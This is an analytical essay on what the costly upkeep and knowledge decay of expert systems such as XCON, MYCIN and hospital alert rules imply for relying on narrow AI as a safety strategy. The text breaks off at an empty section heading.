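# What the upkeep of expert systems shows about narrow AI as a safety strategy

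## Expert systems and the proposal to rely on narrow AI

An expert system is a program that solves problems in one field by applying knowledge that people have written down, usually as if-then rules. Researchers built the first ones at American universities in the late 1960s and the 1970s, and companies and hospitals have run them since about 1980. Some stayed in use long enough that the products, drugs and regulations they dealt with changed, and their owners had to decide how much work to put into keeping the rules correct.

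Some researchers propose making AI safer by relying, wherever possible, on narrow AI, meaning systems able, or permitted, to work only on one bounded kind of task. The alternative is a general model, which is trained on broad data and can attempt tasks in almost any field. General models are hard to test, and these researchers fear that people will be unable to control the most capable ones. Expert systems are an early form of narrow AI, so the records of what it took to maintain them are relevant to the proposal.

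### How an expert system works

The rules are stored in the knowledge base. The working memory holds the facts of the current case and changes as the program runs. A program called the inference engine compares the rules with the facts and draws conclusions. Dabrowski and Fong (1991), in *Guide to Expert System Building Tools for Microcomputers*, contrast this layout with conventional software, which mixes knowledge of the subject with instructions for running the program. An expert system keeps its rules separate from the engine, in a form that people who cannot program can read. A knowledge engineer, the specialist who turns an expert's knowledge into rules, can add a rule without rewriting the engine.

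A small invented case shows the parts at work. A heating firm takes calls about faulty boilers, and its knowledge engineer has written three rules:

- **Low-pressure rule:** if the call is open and the gauge reads below 1 bar, record that the boiler has lost water.
- **Refill rule:** if the call is open and the boiler has lost water, tell the customer to refill it and close the call.
- **Leak rule:** if the call is open, the boiler has lost water and the customer already refilled it within the past month, book an engineer to look for a leak and close the call.

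A customer rings, and the clerk enters that the call is open, that the gauge reads 0.6 bar and that the customer refilled the boiler nine days ago. These facts go into working memory, and the engine starts to repeat a three-step cycle. *OPS5 User's Manual* (Forgy, 1981) describes this cycle for a programming language that many expert systems used. In the match step, the engine finds every rule whose conditions all hold. In the select step, it picks one of them. In the act step, it carries out that rule's instructions, which usually changes the working memory. It then goes back to matching, and stops when no rule matches.

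On the first pass, only the low-pressure rule matches, so the engine adds the fact that the boiler has lost water. On the second pass, all three rules match, so the engine has to choose one. OPS5 never runs a rule twice on the same unchanged facts, which eliminates the low-pressure rule (early systems without this ban could loop forever). It ranks the other two by how recent their matching facts are and how specific their conditions are. The leak rule ranks higher on both because it uses everything the refill rule uses and one more fact. The engine books the visit and closes the call. On the third pass, no rule matches a closed call, so the run ends.

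If the firm had started with only the first two rules and added the leak rule after a winter of customers topping up leaking boilers every week, nobody would have had to edit the refill rule. Rules with more specific conditions take precedence, so the leak rule would take over only in the cases it was written for. Forgy gives this ease of adding rules as a main reason for the selection method, and it is a large part of the appeal of rules. It may not hold in a system with a few thousand of them.

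Suppose the customer also mentions a smell of gas, and the clerk types that in. None of the three rules tests for gas. An OPS5 rule matches whenever the facts in its conditions are present, whatever else is in working memory, so the engine makes the same three passes and books the same routine visit. Nothing on the clerk's screen suggests anything is missing. This is usually called brittleness, meaning failure without warning on cases the system's developers did not foresee.

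The boiler rules run forward, from facts to conclusions, but many expert systems run backward from a possible conclusion. Dabrowski and Fong illustrate this with five rules for a broken factory machine. The engine starts with a possible cause, such as a burned-out generator, and finds that its rule requires the generator light to be on and the machine to be overheating. If nobody has reported overheating, the engine looks for another rule that would establish it and finds one that infers it from smoke. In either direction, the engine records the rules it used, and the program can show them to a user who asks how it reached its conclusion. This makes expert systems easier to inspect than most later kinds of AI.

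### Where the systems came from

There is some disagreement about which expert system came first. *Expert systems* (Shadbolt, 1989) lists DENDRAL among the contenders. DENDRAL was a Stanford program that worked out the structure of unknown molecules from laboratory measurements. MYCIN, also from Stanford, made expert systems famous in the 1970s. It helped doctors choose treatment for infections such as meningitis and bacteremia (bacteria in the blood).

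The University of Calgary's *Knowledge Based Systems* quotes an example of a MYCIN rule: if the infection is primary bacteremia, the culture came from a normally sterile site and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.7, that the organism is bacteroides. The same course text reproduces a session in which a clinician rejects one of MYCIN's answers. A companion program, TEIRESIAS, then retraces the reasoning and prompts the clinician to check each rule. The rules are correct, but none of them could have placed this organism in its proper family, so TEIRESIAS prompts the clinician to add one that can. The program was impressive for the 1970s, but the repair began only because the clinician already knew which organisms belonged in MYCIN's answer.

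The system that persuaded businesses was R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital sold its VAX machines as collections of parts, about 90 to a typical order, and orders often arrived with necessary parts missing. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes how the program took in a customer's order, added what was missing and drew diagrams for the technician who would assemble the machine. In June 1980 it had 772 rules, 480 of them about configuration itself, plus a separate database describing 420 components. A typical rule covered a very specific situation. For example, if a certain kind of disk drive had no controller yet and two controllers of the right type were free, the rule assigned the drive to both.

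R1 was Digital's fourth try at automating the job. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) write in *Expert Systems* that the first three failed at least partly because their developers used standard programming methods, which made the programs hard to understand and hard to change as the developers learned more. So one purpose of using rules, from the start, was to make upkeep (all the work after first release that keeps a system correct) easier. Upkeep of the program, which Digital renamed XCON, remained costly, though Bobrow and colleagues thought the money was well spent.

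Other firms had reason to want something similar, because experts are scarce, slow to train, and unable to be in two factories at once. Dabrowski and Fong imagine a company whose machines break down around the clock at several sites. If a program could handle 80 percent of the faults that a specialist normally handles, the company could put a copy on every factory floor.

The tools also became cheap. Researchers removed the medical knowledge from MYCIN, leaving an empty program, or "shell," that anyone could fill with rules about another subject. Shells soon ran on ordinary personal computers. Governments also provided money, much of it in reaction to Japan's Fifth Generation computing project of 1981. Britain responded with the £350 million Alvey programme. In 1987 the computer scientist Alan Bundy, whom Shadbolt quotes, described a typical British commercial system as a fault-finder for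 one piece of equipment, with fewer than 100 rules, running on a PC. Bundy had not expected such a simple mechanism to solve so many useful problems. The famous large systems did less well, and by Shadbolt's count four of six early landmarks never got beyond the prototype stage.

### What people now mean by "narrow"

Expert systems were intended to be narrow from the beginning. Bobrow and colleagues wrote that the word "expert" was meant to imply narrow specialization as well as competence, and that the systems often succeeded because of their narrow focus. People have since applied the word "narrow" to software that works quite differently, and participants in the present debate often switch between the meanings.

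A hand-written rule base, like R1 or the boiler program, is narrow because it contains only what somebody put there. MYCIN linked symptoms to diseases without a model of how diseases cause them. Bobrow and colleagues also noticed that the rules in such systems often leave out the limits of the knowledge they express, as the boiler program's rules do in the case of the smell of gas.

A model trained for one task is also narrow, but nobody writes its rules. Developers collect examples labeled with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output fits them. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) takes its examples from policing, where forces use such models to match faces or to estimate the chance that someone will reoffend. Because the task is fixed and the output is a score or a category, testers can calculate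 an error rate and compare it across ethnic groups or ages. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) states that the measured behavior holds on the condition that inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. When inputs no longer resemble that data, the old error rate stops being informative, and the owner has to gather new examples and train the model again, because there is no single faulty rule to find and fix.

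The third use of the word covers a general model restricted to one job. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) similarly defines "domain-specific agents" as systems built on a language model, with a fixed scope of tasks and access only to the tools those tasks need. A hospital might give a general model its own drug guidelines and instruct it to answer questions about nothing else. Relins and Birks do not count such systems as narrow AI, even when a general model performs only one step in a longer chain. They write that the distinction "must follow the model, not the wrapper," because a general model keeps its open-ended output, learned bias and ability to produce plausible explanations even when it is restricted.

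Relins and Birks seem to have the stronger argument about testing. A hospital can learn little about a model that can produce any sentence from its error rate on a bounded task. For upkeep, though, the wrapper deserves more attention than they give it, because it contains the hand-written knowledge. An assistant is curated if people choose its content or sources and keep them current, and its guidelines can go out of date much as an expert system's rules can.

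The historical record applies directly to hand-written rule bases, but only by analogy to models trained on one task and to restricted general models. The analogy is fairly loose for single-task models, which also go out of date as the world changes but take a different kind of work to repair. For a restricted general model, the analogy is close for the documents and instructions that staff maintain by hand, but weak for the model itself. A language model may well react to the smell of gas without anyone having written a rule about it. It might also do some of the upkeep, which no program could do for Digital in 1980. Evidence about the work of keeping knowledge current therefore applies better to these models than evidence about how the old systems failed.

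### The proposal

The safety case for narrow systems starts from the view that danger comes from a combination of traits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence within a domain as the hardest to control. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, counts as easy to control because it is highly capable at one task but neither autonomous nor general. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of an essay against building smarter-than-human general AI, proposes keeping the full combination off limits and getting most of the benefits from "Tool AI," which includes systems that are "capable but narrow and very controllable." It concedes that narrow systems may have weaknesses in unusual cases. For public services, Relins and Birks recommend that agencies prefer a narrow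 tool where one can do the job and the data and expertise to build it exist, and that they record the finding where no narrow tool is viable. The idea predates these texts, and LessWrong's *Tool AI* credits the term to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. His example was Google Maps, which plots a route and leaves the driving to the user. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that tools would raise similar safety problems, and the dispute over how much risk narrowness removes has continued since.

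All of these versions need the narrow system to stay correct after its builders have finished. Imagine that a manufacturer brings out a boiler that runs normally at 0.5 bar. The low-pressure rule is now wrong for that boiler, although nobody has changed the rule. This is knowledge decay, in which a knowledge base that isn't updated becomes incorrect as the world changes. Someone at the heating firm has to hear about the new model, work out which rules it affects, change them and test the result, then repeat this for the next model. Relins and Birks do consider the expense of building narrow tools, and even see an advantage in it, because it keeps such systems few enough for auditors to follow. Upkeep is a further expense that continues for as long as anyone uses the system. The history of expert systems offers evidence on how much upkeep costs and what happens to a narrow system and its users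 when nobody pays for it.

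## Why a growing rule base becomes harder to change

R1, later called XCON, is a good case for studying upkeep because Digital used it in regular production for years and its developers published figures along the way. In April 1980 McDermott, one of the developers, drew the general lesson that refining and extending the knowledge in a rule-based system is "quite easy." By 1987 the program had become so hard to change that Digital was rewriting it in a new language.

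### The first two years

*The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) describes R1's development stage by stage. The first version took about three person-months to write and had about 250 rules, enough to configure simple orders. From its mistakes on harder orders, McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had about 750 rules, and special situations had turned out to require twice as much knowledge as the basic task. The experts could not list these situations in advance. They noticed mistakes in R1's output, and explaining a mistake usually reminded them of related cases, so McDermott got several new rules each time.

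In late 1979 Digital tested the program on 50 recent orders. Six experts checked the results and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and people at Digital expected the program to configure at least 90 percent of orders correctly before long. Factories then began using it, and from May to December 1980 their staff reported problems with about 40 percent of orders. The reports divided fairly evenly among wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the order as entered, and complaints about configurations that were actually fine. The first three are faults in the knowledge base, so roughly a quarter of all orders exposed one. McDermott attributed the problems to the program having met only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. Although configuring one model of computer is a very narrow task, a careful two-month test still misled Digital about how well the program would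 do it.

Users also wanted things nobody had planned. In July 1980 a factory manager complained that R1 added missing parts to incomplete orders, although this was one of the main reasons Digital had wanted the program. The factory preferred to assemble whatever it could and ask the customer about the rest. Meeting that request took about 50 new rules. Special instructions for customers who bought many similar machines took another 100, floor plans took another 100, and filling the gaps revealed by problem reports took about 100 more. McDermott noted that the first two of these additions required almost no change to existing rules. This is good evidence that a rule base is easy to extend, at least while it has fewer than a thousand rules.

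Earlier in 1980, McDermott and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon had rewritten R1 in OPS5, a newer version of its programming language. Translating the rules one by one would have taken a few weeks, but they spent four person-months reorganizing them and ended up with about 500 rules that did more than the old 750. (The 772 rules that McDermott counted in June 1980 belonged to the old version.) Some of the reduction came from features of the new language and from dropping unnecessary checks, but about 150 rules disappeared because they were redundant, one general rule could replace several, or there was a simpler way to do the same thing. McDermott was surprised by how much smaller the program had become. He concluded that a rule base that grows piece by piece tends to become convoluted and hard for people to read, and he predicted that R1, which had been in regular use for only a few months,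 would need more than one rewrite.

### Handing the program over

Digital set up a group of 12 people to look after R1 and had filled every post by December 1980. Besides the manager, three people collected component data, five maintained and extended the rules, and three worked on "process development," which meant getting information to and from the factories, engineers and sales staff who dealt with R1. In each factory, the technical editor who used to configure the machines now checked R1's diagrams before anyone built from them. An engineer read each problem report to decide whether R1 had made a mistake and what had caused it, then passed the report to whoever could fix the problem.

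The five people responsible for XCON's rules each needed about three months to become proficient in the OPS5 language. *R1 And Beyond*, an account by Polit, a Digital engineer, reports that the group needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before it could maintain the program by itself. The difference suggests that the group spent much of the year learning what the existing rules did and why.

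Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. When Carnegie Mellon delivered XSEL, a companion to XCON that helped salespeople put orders together, the XCON maintainers had no time to look after it, so Digital had to train more people. It then set up a formal program, with a 14-week introductory course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship in building expert systems. Polit says the program was meant to produce people who could support existing systems, not researchers. A company that wanted a new maintainer therefore had to plan about a year ahead.

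McDermott also worried that some of R1's supporters at Digital still expected the program to be finished one day. He had told them it would need a long apprenticeship, and he thought they had accepted that. He was less sure they had accepted that it would keep making mistakes afterwards, as human experts do.

### Half the rules every year

Most of the later growth came from new products. McDermott thought the project had survived partly because it began with a single VAX model. The older PDP-11 line had more than ten times as many components and less clear-cut configuration rules. Digital extended XCON to other VAX models and then to the PDP-11s. According to Kube-Dojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an online history, by November 1983 the program could configure every system that Digital sold in significant volume, using 5,500 component descriptions.

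*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year. *Configuring the Computer System*, a set of University of Auckland course notes, gives a higher count for 1988.

| Date | Rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | about 750 | McDermott |
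| Mid-1980, after the first rewrite | about 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | about 850 | McDermott |
| 1982 | about 2,000 | Kube-Dojo |
| About 1983 | 2,500 | Polit |
| November 1983 | about 3,300 | Kube-Dojo |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |
| September 1988 | 10,129 | University of Auckland |

Changing half of R1's 6,200 rules each year means 3,100 changes, or about 12 every working day. Wright (1993), who worked on PROSE, a similar program at AT&T, called upkeep the most serious drawback of R1 and cited an estimate by Digital that 40 to 50 percent of its product knowledge changed each year. At 40 percent, about 10 rules would change each working day. If each change took one person half a day, including finding the right rule and testing the result, 10 to 12 changes a day would occupy five or six people full time, not counting the work of adding new products.

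The upkeep seems to have been worth it for Digital. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, also a set of course notes, reports that the program had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, was 95 to 98 percent accurate, and saved $25 million a year. According to the Auckland notes, Digital itself claimed to save about $40 million a year by avoiding mistakes in orders. It isn't clear whether either figure allows for the cost of upkeep, but both are large enough to pay for a sizable staff.

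The program worked well and paid for itself, but Soloway and colleagues reported that it was getting steadily harder to change. The difficulty comes from the ways rules affect each other. A load of 12 rules a day doesn't explain it, because a bigger rule base can need more people without any single change taking more effort in 1987 than it did in 1980.

### How one rule can break another

Suppose the heating firm with the boiler program starts selling service contracts. Its knowledge engineer adds a contract rule: if the call is open, the boiler has lost water and the customer has a contract, offer the free annual service and close the call. The rule does what the firm wants and passes a test on a typical customer.

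Then a customer with a contract calls nine days after refilling the boiler. Both the new rule and the leak rule match. Each uses three facts, so neither is more specific, and OPS5 picks the rule with the more recent facts. If the clerk entered the refill last, the customer gets the right answer. If the clerk entered the contract last, the program offers the annual service and closes the call. The leak rule requires an open call, so it no longer matches, and nobody comes to look for the leak.

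Neither rule is wrong on its own, but the engine's selection method determines which one runs first, and nobody wrote that choice down. The rules also share one working memory, so when one of them closes the call, the other rules that need an open call can't run. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) proposed replacing implicit selection with explicit instructions, partly because implicit selection makes the behavior of rules hard to predict.

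McDermott wrote that R1 relied heavily on the preference for more specific rules. A maintainer who finds that a rule applies too widely will normally add a condition to it. This makes the rule more specific, so it matches fewer cases, but in those cases it may now run before rules that used to run first.

An experienced knowledge engineer can guard against such accidents by writing the order of work into the conditions. XCON's developers did this a great deal, as a real rule shows. The Auckland notes reproduce it from Barker and O'Connor (1989), in *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*. It puts one type of disk drive, the RL02, into a cabinet, and it has 14 conditions and five actions. In plain words, it applies if:

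- the program has reached the step of mounting equipment in cabinets (condition 1);
- the computer is not one of five listed VAX models (2);
- no drive that uses a different connection, the "idc bus," is still waiting for a place (3);
- an RL02 is waiting for a place in a cabinet, it is the first in line, and it already has a controller (4);
- no other RL02 with a controller closer to the processor is waiting (5);
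- the drive needs a cable to a controller and has no connection yet (6 and 7);
- its controller needs a matching cable and has no drive connected yet (8 to 10);
- the general-purpose cabinets have no disk space left (11);
- a disk cabinet of a suitable type is available, with its top space free (12 to 14).

The rule then marks the drive as placed and the top space as occupied, records the drive's position and its connection to the controller, and creates labels for the diagram.

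Eight of these conditions describe the equipment. The other six (1, 3, 5, 7, 10 and 11) mainly control the order of work, keeping the rule from running too early, too late or twice. Comments in the notes explain what most of the conditions are for, but the engine processes all 14 the same way. A maintainer who saw condition 3 without its comment could easily mistake it for a fact about which drives fit together.

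A new product could also break an old rule through condition 3. Suppose Digital brings out a new drive for the idc bus. A maintainer adds its description to the component database and writes a rule to mount it, but sets that rule to run at a later step. An order then comes in for one new drive and one RL02. When the program reaches the mounting step, the new drive is still unplaced, so condition 3 fails and the RL02 rule does not run. By the time the program has placed the new drive, the mounting step is over, so condition 1 fails instead. The program never places the RL02, even though nobody has changed its rule.

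R1's design would probably have hidden the mistake. The program treated a step as finished when no more rules for that step matched. McDermott had found that it needed no separate check for completion, and the 1980 rewrite removed about 100 rules that had performed one. This works well as long as the rules are complete, but when a rule fails to run, the program continues as if there were nothing left to do. Unless another rule happened to look for unplaced drives, Digital would have learned of the problem from a factory.

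### How many interactions are there?

To be certain that a new rule did no harm, a maintainer would have to check it against every existing rule. As the rule base grew about eightfold, from 750 rules to 6,200, the number of possible pairs of rules grew 68-fold, from 280,875 to 19,216,900.

The number of possible pairs of rules considerably overstates the problem, because most pairs never interact. R1's developers grouped the rules by subtask, and a rule about floor plans does not normally compete with a rule about disk drives. In 1980 McDermott measured how closely the rules were connected. Excluding rules that only produced output, R1 had 666 rules, and on average three different rules could run immediately after any one of them. That makes about 2,000 direct links, out of more than 440,000 possible ones (counting A followed by B separately from B followed by A). If the average was still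 three in 1987, 6,200 rules would have had about 18,600 direct links, and the number of links would have grown only in proportion to the number of rules.

But an average of three doesn't count the indirect effects of rules. McDermott's technical report of April 1980 describes the information the program needed before it could plug a circuit board into its rack. The board sent its data along a shared channel called the unibus. If the unibus became too long, the program had to add a signal repeater, which took up space in the same box as the boards. To calculate the length, the program first had to assign the boxes to cabinets and choose the cables between the racks. So a change to a rule about cables could affect some orders dozens of rules later, by adding a repeater that might leave too little room for a board, so that the customer needed another box or even another cabinet.

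The real number of interactions therefore lies between the number of direct links and the number of possible pairs, and nobody seems to know where. This uncertainty is a large part of the problem for a maintainer, because even if a change affects only five other rules, somebody has to identify them.

### Why outsiders could not edit MYCIN's rules

Someone who wrote the rules may remember how they fit together. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) examines the problems other people face when they work with them. Clancey was at Stanford, building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. Although the rules gave good advice about infections, they were very hard to explain. For the same reasons, people who had not written them found them hard to modify.

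One of Clancey's examples is a MYCIN rule with five conditions: the patient has meningitis, there is only circumstantial evidence about the cause, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. If all five hold, there is some evidence for two particular bacteria. Only the last condition expresses the medical insight. MYCIN worked backward and checked conditions in the order they were written, so the first three determined which questions it settled first. About 40 rules contained similar opening conditions. The rule's writers included the age condition because they assumed that children are not alcoholics, and it kept MYCIN from asking whether a child was one.

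Suppose a newcomer tidied up this rule by moving the alcoholism condition to the front. The rule would be logically the same, but MYCIN might now ask about drinking before it had determined whether the meningitis was bacterial, and it might ask this about a five-year-old. A newcomer could also make the opposite mistake and assume that the order of the rules mattered. MYCIN tried all the rules for a given goal in numerical order, but Clancey found that this order was completely arbitrary. The rule base didn't show which orderings were deliberate.

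The rules also left out the reasons behind them. One MYCIN rule barred prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, but did not record that the drug accumulates in growing bones and permanently discolors the teeth. A doctor who knows this can still prescribe the drug if the infection might otherwise kill the child. A maintainer needs the reason too, for example to decide whether the rule should cover a new, related drug.

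Some terms had also become vague. "Significance" came to mean both that there was evidence of infection and that a laboratory culture was free of contamination. Each author only needed the term to lead to the right conclusion, so MYCIN's answers stayed correct and no test would have revealed the problem. Only the next person who tried to write a rule about significance would have had trouble.

Clancey later reorganized the rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, which kept the medical facts separate from the strategy for using them. This took many hours of consultation with the rules' original authors. Stanford could still ask them, but an organization whose rule authors had left would have had to guess. Clancey recommended good documentation and a well-structured design, as for any other program, and suggested labeling each piece of knowledge by its purpose. He admitted that the labeling might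 burden experts, who would have to classify their knowledge as well as supply it.

MYCIN was a research program that used backward chaining, and XCON ran in a factory and used forward chaining. In both, people had used rule conditions to control the order of work, so the problem is unlikely to have come from one engine or one careless team. The if-then format encourages it, because a condition is the easiest place to put an instruction about order.

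When rules carry weights, as MYCIN's did, correcting a rule can also make its remaining errors harder to outweigh, even if every author documented everything. *Sociopathic Knowledge Bases* (Wilkins and Ma, 1989) studied rules that a program had derived from 104 medical cases. One rule treated surgery, combined with a certain type of infection, as evidence for the bacterium klebsiella, with a weight of 0.77. It wrongly suggested klebsiella in eight cases. The obvious repair, restricting the rule to neurosurgery, reduces the errors to two but raises the weight to 0.92, so in those two cases the other rules have stronger wrong evidence to outweigh.

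Wilkins and Ma criticized the standard method of the time, the case-by-case repair that TEIRESIAS had pioneered. They found that correcting one case often made others go wrong, and that an automated version of the method seldom arrived at an acceptable set of rules. Sometimes the best solution was to delete a rule that was reasonable by itself. They proved that choosing the best set of rules to keep is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast for every large rule base. Their result is less worrying for XCON, whose rules had no weights for strength of evidence, than for medical systems that add up weighted evidence. They noted that adjusting the weights by hand might have helped, but they had ruled this out because their weights came from statistics.

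### The second rewrite

Digital responded to XCON's problems with a new rule language, RIME, and began writing a successor, XCON-in-RIME. Yen and colleagues call maintaining the old program a "nightmare" and say one of the main difficulties was that nobody had properly specified what each rule was for. In the drive rule above, for example, a reader has to work out which conditions describe equipment and which describe the order of work. The general remedy is to state the order of work explicitly in one place, so that a maintainer can change it without searching through each rule's conditions.

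Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) explain in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator That Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that Digital's product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain. In the rewrite, Digital therefore divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialize in some of the products. Rules can still interact, but modules can limit how much of the rule base someone has to search after making a change.

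Soloway and colleagues compared XCON-in-RIME with the old program to assess how much easier the new version might be to maintain. Their assessment deserves some caution. Digital was still writing the new version in 1987, so they were judging its potential without any record of its upkeep. Bachant, one of the three, worked for Digital. The old program had also looked easy to extend when it was new.

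The Auckland count of 10,129 rules in September 1988 is more than 60 percent above the figure for 1987. Some of the increase may come from the new language, because splitting a complicated rule into several clearer ones raises the total. In 1989, a decade after the first prototype, Digital's staff were still publishing lessons from the program. XCON's history in the 1990s is poorly documented. The Middlesex notes record only that a system of this kind needed expensive rewriting to keep it working.

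## How curated knowledge goes out of date

Digital's staff could usually learn about a new disk drive in advance, because their own company made it. Most owners of a knowledge base get less warning. Their rules depend on facts controlled by other people, such as lawmakers, drug companies or the team that runs a hospital's database, and those people may not know the rules exist.

Knowledge decay has three main causes, and the heating firm could face all of them. The field itself can change, as with the new boiler that runs normally at 0.5 bar. The surrounding software can change. If the firm's new call-logging system records pressure in kilopascals, a reading of 0.6 bar is stored as 60, which is not below 1, so the low-pressure rule stops matching. The cases can also change. If the firm takes on several hundred holiday cottages whose owners visit twice a year, the leak rule will miss nearly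 every leak in them because it requires a refill within the past month, though it will still work for ordinary homes.

### A simple model of decay

Suppose a share c of the rules becomes wrong each year, at random, and nobody repairs them. The chance that a rule is still current after t years is (1 − c)^t. If a case needs k rules, the chance that all of them are current is (1 − c)^(tk).

If 5 percent of rules go out of date each year (c) and each case uses 10 rules (k), about 60 percent of cases will use only current rules after one year, and 36 percent after two. After two years, 90 percent of the individual rules are still correct, so an owner who counted stale rules would think the system much more reliable than its users find it.

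The model can also allow for repair. If maintainers fix each rule L years after it becomes wrong, the system settles at (1 − c)^(Lk). With the same c and k, a delay of one month keeps 96 percent of cases fully current, and a delay of three years keeps 21 percent. The time it takes to notice a fault therefore matters as much as the rate at which the world changes. XCON shows how much repair can do. About half its rules changed every year, which without repair would leave about one ten-rule case in a thousand untouched after a year, yet Digital kept the program at 95 percent accuracy or better. (Many of those changes also added something new and did not correct an error.)

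The formula assumes that rules go stale independently and at the same rate, and that cases use all of them equally often. It also counts a case as affected whenever one of its rules is stale, although a stale rule sometimes still gives the right answer.

In practice, rules go stale in clusters, mainly because one event tends to affect many related rules. Imagine 1,000 rules divided into 100 topics, with each case using the ten rules of one topic. If 50 rules scattered across the topics go stale, about 40 percent of cases use at least one of them. If the 50 stale rules instead make up five whole topics, only 5 percent of cases are affected, but the system is out of date for everyone who asks about those topics. A spot check of a few dozen cases could easily miss the problem.

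### When the field changes

Law is an extreme case. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, contrast it with finding faults in machines. A machine stays much the same for as long as people use it, so the maintainers of a fault-finding program mostly add knowledge and seldom need to remove any. When a legislature amends or repeals a law, or a court overturns an accepted interpretation in a single judgment, existing rules may become "useless overnight."

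The two researchers were working with British Coal on a system for handling employees' claims for work injuries. In a typical year the clerks had to keep up with 10 to 20 court judgments in British Coal cases, another 5 involving other employers, up to 20 new statutory instruments (regulations made under an Act of Parliament), 10 technical instructions and 10 to 15 decisions about company policy. British Coal expected about 30 more changes from other sources, such as doctors accepting that a certain substance causes dermatitis, or a firm of solicitors starting to issue writs if a claim was not settled within a certain time. That is up to 100 changes a year, or about two a week. Many were minor, but a change in a solicitor's habits would not appear in any official publication, so somebody had to notice it.

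Once somebody has noticed a change, the affected rules can be hard to find. Bench-Capon and Coenen give the example of an old British pension for people who were over pensionable age on 5 July 1948. A separate section of the Act set that age at 65 for men and 60 for women. An expert who worked from claim forms might have shortened this to "men over 108 and women over 103," which was correct when Bench-Capon and Coenen wrote but would need updating every 5 July. A rule that used dates of birth would avoid the yearly update. But if Parliament changed the pensionable age, a maintainer who searched for 65 would find neither rule.

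Bench-Capon and Coenen thought that the upkeep of expert systems, more than the difficulty of building them, kept large organizations from using them routinely. They were developing maintenance tools, so they had some reason to stress the problem, but British Coal's own numbers support their view.

In medicine, the official source for a rule may also be out of date. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) points out that clinical guidelines can become outdated between revisions that are several years apart. A rule that matches its guideline exactly can therefore still give outdated advice.

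### When the surrounding software changes

Hospitals offer the best evidence about this cause, because their record systems log every alert. Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians alerts, reminders or suggestions about a patient. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four alerts that had gone wrong at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. (Adam Wright, who led the work, is not the Wright who worked on PROSE.)

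One alert concerned amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat that often causes an underactive thyroid. The alert suggested a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In November 2009 someone changed the drug's internal code from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert's rule, which still looked for code 40.

The fault had no obvious effect at first, because patients who already took amiodarone kept the old code in their records and the alert still worked for them. New patients had the new code, but even a working alert would not have appeared until they had taken the drug for a year. After that the number of alerts fell slowly, as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and new patients started. In February 2013 Adam Wright picked this alert as an example while demonstrating the system for another study, and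 it failed to appear for several test patients. The hospital fixed the rule the next day, three years and three months after the fault began.

To estimate how many alerts were lost, the researchers fitted a trend line to daily alert counts from normal periods, adjusting for weekends, and compared it with the counts during the fault. They expected 33,293 alerts and found 23,519, a shortfall of 9,774. The number of patients who missed a test reminder is smaller, because the same alert can appear many times for one person.

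The team then plotted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead, which Massachusetts law requires, had not fired for 850 days. Someone, apparently by accident, had added conditions on the child's sex and smoking status to the rule. Neither condition specified a value, so neither could ever be met. The hospital's change log showed no edits since 2006, and an automatic log was faulty, so Wright and colleagues had to restore backup tapes to find out what had happened. This was an editing mistake rather than decay, but it shows how little a hospital may know about the history of its own rules.

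The other two faults were much more obvious, and users complained about both almost immediately. After a software upgrade meant to tidy up the code, doctors opening the record of a healthy two-month-old boy saw reminders for mammograms and Pap smears. In the other case, a separate service that classified drugs broke after a server restart, and the alert system began recommending drugs such as aspirin for heart patients who already took them.

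Other hospitals have the same problem. In the team's small, unrepresentative survey of 29 chief medical information officers, 27 had seen at least one malfunction. For *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues later collected 68 malfunctions from 14 American sites. Of these, 37 had been present since the alert's first day, so only 31 were working alerts that later failed. New or changed codes were a common cause. One site switched its stored weights from pounds to kilograms, a change much like the one in the heating firm's gauge readings.

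*Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) is the most useful study for estimating a rate of decay. It covers five years of activity for 226 alerts at Oregon Health and Science University, or 8,300 months of alert operation. An expert looked at each alert's history and picked out 21 with odd patterns. Four were malfunctions, eight had innocent explanations, and the researchers could not classify the other nine. Nobody had previously noticed any of the four malfunctions, which included a flu vaccination reminder that staff had forgotten to switch on in two winters.

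Four malfunctions in 8,300 months is about 0.6 percent of alerts per year, or 1.9 percent if all nine unexplained cases were malfunctions too. Both rates are much lower than the 5 percent in the example above. Each alert mostly works alone, so k is close to 1, and between 83 and 94 percent of the alerts would still function after ten years without repair. But the method could detect only faults that changed how often an alert appeared, so it would have missed an alert that appeared at a steady rate but recommended a treatment from the previous decade.

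### When the cases change

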